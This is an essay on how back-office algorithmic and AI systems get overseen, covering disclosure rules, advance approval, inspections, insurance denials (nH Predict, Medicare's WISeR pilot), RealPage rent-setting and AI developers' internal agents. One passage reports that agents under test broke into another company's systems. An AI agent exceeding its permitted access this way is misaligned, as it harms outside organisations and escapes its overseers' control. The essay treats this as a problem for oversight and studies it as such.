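In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that disclosure does little if nobody has the power to act on it. It can also leave individuals to protect themselves by reading documents they don't understand, and an organisation can use it to hide an important fact among many unimportant ones. A disclosure may also become outdated when the system changes. Ananny and Crawford suggest examining how people, institutions and software work together, because the code alone may not explain the result.

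Employers can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 without breaking New York's Local Law 144. The Cornell students could not always find the required documents, and those they did find were often among privacy policies and diversity statements. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which removed the record needed to show any change.

But disclosure is still useful, even if it isn't enough on its own. The Comptroller's staff could recheck 32 companies only because those companies had published something and outside researchers had collected it. New York has no central collection, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits. Requiring employers to send the city a copy would take little effort and would let the department see which employers had failed to renew an audit, although it still wouldn't know about those that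 had never filed one.

### Green's case for approval in advance

Many governments also rely on an official to review the software's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they fail in two ways. People are generally poor at spotting an algorithm's errors. The promise of human review also makes it easier for agencies to adopt software they should have rejected, and lets them blame the reviewer if something goes wrong.

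Green and Yiling Chen had tested part of this argument. They asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's estimate. Those who saw the estimate made better predictions, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone and couldn't reliably tell when it was wrong. The participants were not judges, so trained officials might do better. Still, the experiments show that a government should test whether reviewers catch mistakes rather than assume they will.

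Green proposes two steps before an agency may use an algorithm. First, the agency must show in writing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that any planned human review works. Then the public or its representatives must be able to examine this justification and must approve it before the agency goes ahead. This moves the burden of proof from the person harmed to the agency, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error first.

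An honest justification for Robodebt would have had to include the early evidence that income averaging was usually inaccurate and the legal advice against it, so the scheme would have been very hard to approve. But officials did not give ministers or the Ombudsman the full facts, so requiring prior approval would have helped only if the reviewers could demand the underlying documents.

Public approval may also work poorly for dull or technical systems. Few people are likely to attend a meeting about benefits software, so the supplier and the agency might be the best-prepared participants. People may support a system's aims in a consultation and then reject its results, as happened with England's exam grades. Advance approval can't catch a fault that appears later, such as the missing code on one of Knight Capital's servers. Green's proposal is a sensible way to stop unjustified systems,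 but there is much less evidence about how well it works than about the failures it is meant to prevent.

### Inspections have the best evidence

The strongest evidence for any of these designs comes from outside AI. In a field experiment in Indonesia, published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken compared two ways of reducing theft from more than 600 village road projects. Some villages were told that government auditors would certainly inspect their project; the usual chance was about 4%. In others, Olken encouraged residents to attend meetings and monitor the project themselves. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the work should have cost. The promise of an audit reduced unexplained spending by eight percentage points, while extra participation by residents had little effect on average.

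In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired and paid the firms that checked their pollution, much as New York employers hire their bias auditors. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

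Fair hiring is harder to measure than roads or factory waste, because no inspector can find out for certain who would have been the best employee. The Indian result should still apply to the factual parts of Local Law 144, such as whether an auditor used real applicants and whether an employer left out a bad result. The comparison with the road audits is closer for software that calculates a benefit from someone's income, because inspectors can usually establish the right answer.

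Inspections cost more than notices, but they may not be very expensive. As an invented example, suppose the city inspected 500 employers a year and spent two working days on each. Those 1,000 days would require about four and a half full-time staff. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost about $680,000, or $1,360 per employer, which is less than the maximum penalty for one violation lasting one day. A disputed case with lawyers on both sides would take far longer than two days.

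The department would also need to know which employers to inspect. Gerchick and colleagues found that the 116 audits covered software from only 22 vendors, so asking the vendors for lists of their New York customers might be quicker than searching employers' websites. Many vendors are based outside the city and might refuse, but even a partial list would include employers that had never published an audit, the group that both reviews of the 32 companies left out.

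## What should we expect for AI in back-office work?

Hiring software is one kind of back-office AI, which an organisation uses in its own processes without putting it in contact with the people it affects. By 2026 insurers were using such AI to review claims, and public agencies were using it to summarise case files and flag possible fraud. Landlords were using it to get suggested rents, banks were using it to check transactions for signs of money laundering, and technology companies were letting it write, test and run software. An employee often signs off on the result, so a patient whose claim is denied or a tenant whose rent goes up usually hears only from a person or by letter.

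Nobody has a full count of these systems, but the US government publishes a partial one. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, about twice the total for December 2024. The agencies classed 445 of these as "high-impact", which broadly means that the output is a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, and many of the other uses don't make decisions about people. Still, 445 is a lot of systems for the public to follow, and the inventory doesn't cover private companies.

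Wider use of AI in back-office work will not necessarily lead to more public scandals. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the administration was more capable and more digital, after adjusting for growth in AI activity. Such governments may make fewer mistakes. They may also resolve more of them internally before journalists find out, and the correlation cannot separate these two explanations.

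### Five questions about a system

The history of trading, aviation, credit and welfare software suggests five things to ask about a back-office system:

- Can the people it harms trace the harm to it?
- Do they belong to an organisation, such as a union or trade association, that can collect cases?
- Has someone kept complete records of what the system did?
- Does a permanent supervisor have access to those records and a duty to look for this kind of harm?
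- Do failures happen all at once, or to one person at a time?

Adding up the answers into a score would be misleading, because complaints depend on a traceable harm and organised victims, while inspections depend on records and a supervisor. A system can therefore do badly on several questions and still get checked. Sudden failures, such as those at airlines and trading firms, make both complaints and inspections easier because many people have the same problem at once.

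A supervisor can also lose its independence. Caputo notes that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president. An agency may keep its files and legal powers while new leaders decide not to use them, much as happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025.

Health insurance, rent-setting and AI developers' own agents are useful cases for testing the checklist. People outside the organisations have already found out about all three, so the cases are not a random sample.

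### UnitedHealth and the denials nobody appealed

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many members choose a private Medicare Advantage plan, and these plans often require prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment. In 2023 they made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions and refused 3.2 million requests, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. Appeals therefore reversed just under one in ten refusals, and patients did not challenge about 2.8 million.

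UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to predict how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the program to cut off care in breach of its insurance agreements. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps plan care and does not decide coverage.

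Reports of the case often cite a "90% error rate" for the program. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that patients allegedly got reversed. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If there were 100,000 denials, patients would have appealed 200 and won 180, leaving 99,800 untested. The number of wrong denials could then be anything from 180 to 99,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal.

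Internal documents show that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and workers who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, although the target may have applied to the average across a worker's patients. Human review is a poor safeguard if reviewers can lose their jobs for disagreeing with the software.

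In this case there are many records, but the insurer holds them. In March 2026 a judge granted all or part of the families' requests in six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial documents* describes tens of thousands of records spanning nearly a decade. The deadline for producing them fell 29 months after the families sued. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for deciding whether the case can go ahead as a class action.

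### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests and are encouraged to use AI.

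The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) supervises the contractors and noticed problems within weeks. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. Ohio's contractor missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most or all of the problems.

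CMS had a contract to enforce and could demand answers. Doctors and hospitals also complained, and they were far better placed to do so than Lokken's family because they handle many cases, have professional associations and lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. The pilot was controversial from the start, so CMS was checking something that people were already watching. But it sent its letters months before KFF Health News published its investigation, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), in June.

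The public learned of the letters much later, and only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the group's first release, about 1,000 pages in September, pointed to delays, denials and reports of patient harm. Cohen works for the group, which opposes much of this use of AI. Hanson is more cautious, noting that the letters do not establish whether anyone lost care they needed.

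Late letters are easy to count, but a doctor has to reread the file to find a wrong refusal. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, the best study so far, reports that steroid injections fell by 15% in the pilot states compared with the rest of the country, and other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had considered including but left out showed no decline, so the pilot itself probably caused the drop. The drop in injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. CMS was pressing contractors about backlogs in the first quarter, so part of the early drop probably came from delays rather than judgments that patients could do without treatment. The researchers could not measure wrong refusals because they could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

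That question is urgent because Medicare pays the contractors a share of the money it saves. They lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. Suppose a procedure costs $2,000 and the contractor's share is 10%, or $200. If patients appealed 12% of refusals and won 80% of those appeals, as in the private plans, the contractor would still average about $181 per refusal. The appeal penalty is therefore weak when so few people appeal, though CMS also requires a clinician to review every refusal and cuts payments for poor quality scores.

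Congress can stop the pilot but has not yet done so. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's attempt to cut off the pilot's funding stalled. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December, so legislators will soon have another chance.

### Rents that rose by a few per cent

RealPage sells software that suggests a daily price for each vacant apartment. In October 2022 ProPublica reported that the software used private data on the actual rents nearby competitors charged, and that landlords accepted as many as 90% of its suggestions. In one Seattle neighbourhood, ten firms managed 70% of the apartments in larger buildings, and all ten used the software in at least some of their buildings. Rents can rise without landlords speaking to each other if they follow advice based on one another's data.

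Few tenants knew the software existed. RealPage told potential clients that it could help them beat the market by 3% to 7%. At 3%, a tenant who would otherwise pay $2,000 a month pays an extra $60, and can't tell from the bill whether the software or a housing shortage caused the increase. Kaylee Hutchinson, a tenant in Boston, protested when her landlord raised her rent early in the pandemic, while people were leaving the city. Staff insisted the market rate was 6.5% higher than she was paying, and she could only wonder whether they were inflexible because of an algorithm. It is still unclear how much the software raised rents overall, and RealPage maintains that it lowers them.

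The Justice Department had already examined RealPage in 2017, when it spent months reviewing the company's purchase of its main rival before letting it proceed. The department had relevant experience, since it had earlier reached settlements with eight airlines over software for sharing prices. One of the main designers of RealPage's program had worked for one of those airlines. But in a merger review, regulators mainly consider whether one seller will dominate a market. RealPage's chief executive argued that landlords had plenty of other ways to set prices, though this was irrelevant if the danger came from what RealPage's customers could do together.

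After ProPublica described the software, lawyers could build cases that tenants could not have built on their own. Tenants sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022 and early 2023 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department sued in 2024. In October 2026, four years after the investigation, a court approved tenants' settlements worth nearly $360 million. That is roughly $120 per apartment for a seven-year period, before legal fees, based on the 3 million or so apartments RealPage had expected to price after its 2017 purchase. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

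The federal case against RealPage brought no fine, but it may put the company under a court-appointed monitor. The settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 would also bar RealPage from using rivals' private data to calculate prices, and from training its models on such data unless it is at least a year old. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) doubts that the terms will achieve this and wants the government to check. The government replied that they fully solve the problem, according to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026). Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that five state attorneys general may still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents.

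### AI developers' own agents

AI companies use their own agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write code, run experiments and test other models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident became more widely known because it affected an outside company. If agents damage only the developer's own systems, people outside the company have nothing to report.

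A developer has reason to be careful because, like a trading firm with a faulty algorithm, it suffers many of the losses when its agent makes mistakes. Its engineers can also read detailed logs of what the agent did. But the developer has an incentive to prevent only its own losses, and if it is racing competitors, it may accept risks that outsiders would not.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few laws that deal directly with internal use of AI. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. They have 15 days to report a critical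 safety incident, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns.

This is a kind of police patrol, but each company writes its own reports, and the law doesn't assign any inspector to check logs. It also concerns only very large harms, such as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that cost another company $10 million would be far below that threshold, though the developer might still have to report the break-in if it revealed a greater danger.

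### Five predictions

Applied to the three uses, the checklist gives these answers:

| Question | Health claims | Rent-setting | Developers' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable harm? | Partly: patients see the refusal, seldom the software | Hardly at all | Only if the agents reach someone outside |
| Organised victims? | Doctors and hospitals, but few patients | Only once lawyers took the case | No |
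| Complete records? | Yes, with the insurer or contractor | Yes, with the software company | Probably, with the developer |
| Standing supervisor? | Yes | Yes, but it was looking for something else | A state office that receives summaries |
| Sudden failures? | Rarely | No | Possibly |

Several predictions follow, and later events could prove any of them wrong.

1. Regulators will fix delays and missing letters in AI claims review long before they measure wrong refusals. The prediction fails if, by the end of 2027, CMS publishes an independent recheck of a random sample of WISeR refusals and compensates or treats the patients it finds were wrongly refused.
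2. Software that costs many people a little will reach officials through reporters, insiders or private lawsuits. It would count against this if most of the next ten US government cases about pricing software began with a regulator's own market study, before any press investigation or private suit.
3. Rules will come sooner where professionals lose money along with the public. Doctors have a stake in refused treatment, but no profession loses income when software wrongly flags a benefit claimant for fraud. If more US states require independent testing of benefit-fraud software than restrict AI in health insurance refusals by the end of 2028, this is wrong.
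4. When the public learns of a serious failure involving a developer's internal agents, it will usually be because the agents affected another organisation or an employee spoke up. From 2027 California's emergency office must report each year, in anonymised form, on critical safety incidents. Several incidents in those reports that stayed inside a company and had never made the news would refute the prediction.
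5. The number of publicised failures will be a poor guide to how often systems go wrong. Auditors could test this, and Niu's finding with it, by rechecking random files at 20 agencies. If the agencies with the fewest known incidents also turned out to have the lowest error rates, publicity would be a better guide than expected.

The prediction about developers is the least certain of these, because very few such incidents are known and one new law could change what companies must disclose.

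### Reasons to expect better oversight

These predictions may be too gloomy. The companies behind famous chatbots also sell models to insurers, banks and agencies, and a scandal about a chatbot could make those customers examine the models more closely. Officials may also turn their attention from the chatbot to the models behind it, as the eight states suing OpenAI did when they asked for limits on the development of its models. If the model itself has a fault, such as a tendency to misread dates, finding it in the chatbot could help thousands of back offices that use the same model.

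That requires each business to learn of the fault and review its old decisions, and chatbot laws mostly exempt business uses, so they won't force anyone to do it. The problems in the cases above also came largely from sources other than chatbots, such as RealPage's data and naviHealth's staff targets, and hardly any patient has heard of the WISeR contractors. A famous supplier's reputation seems most likely to help where the business customer names the supplier and ordinary users could reproduce the error.

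Professional liability might do more, since a doctor who signs a refusal or an accountant who signs a set of accounts can be sued or lose a licence, whether or not the public is interested. Insurers may also start asking these professionals how they check AI output. Liability also has a practical advantage over publicity, because a court can order a company to hand over its records.

Yet a doctor's signature does not show that the doctor reviewed the claim. A separate complaint against the insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors used software to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Liability also depends on someone suing, and it works best when lawyers can combine thousands of small claims. They did so against RealPage, and it still took four years.

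The strongest objection is that AI could make "police patrol" oversight, the routine checking of agencies' decisions, require little effort. Caputo argues that courts and legislators could use AI to search large records, translate technical material and find the assumptions behind an agency's decision. Under Caputo's proposal, agencies would keep a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and judges would give more weight to decisions by agencies that had properly audited their tools. Caputo thinks current technology is good enough for the basic version, if someone tests it in each field.

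AI could save auditors a lot of time. In the earlier example of ten serious errors in a million benefit decisions, a random check of 2,000 files would take 4,000 hours and probably find none of them. Suppose instead that an auditor's AI reads every file, catches nine of the ten errors and wrongly flags one correct file in 1,000. Staff would then have about 1,009 files to check, which would take about 2,000 hours. But if the AI wrongly flags one correct file in 100, they would have about 10,000 files to check, which would take about 20,000 hours, so the false alarm rate matters more than the price of the AI.

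An auditor who uses the same AI model as the agency may also repeat the same mistakes. Using a different model would help, and planting files with known errors would show how many the auditor's AI misses. Niu's work suggests a further danger, that officials may see AI summaries instead of the underlying records. An auditor who read only the agency's summaries would miss whatever they left out.

Cheaper audits would make the first and fifth predictions much easier to refute, because CMS could recheck far more refusals for the same money. They would help less where an agency ignores the findings, as the department behind Robodebt ignored its own analysis. Someone outside the agency would need the right to see the files and the power to order corrections.
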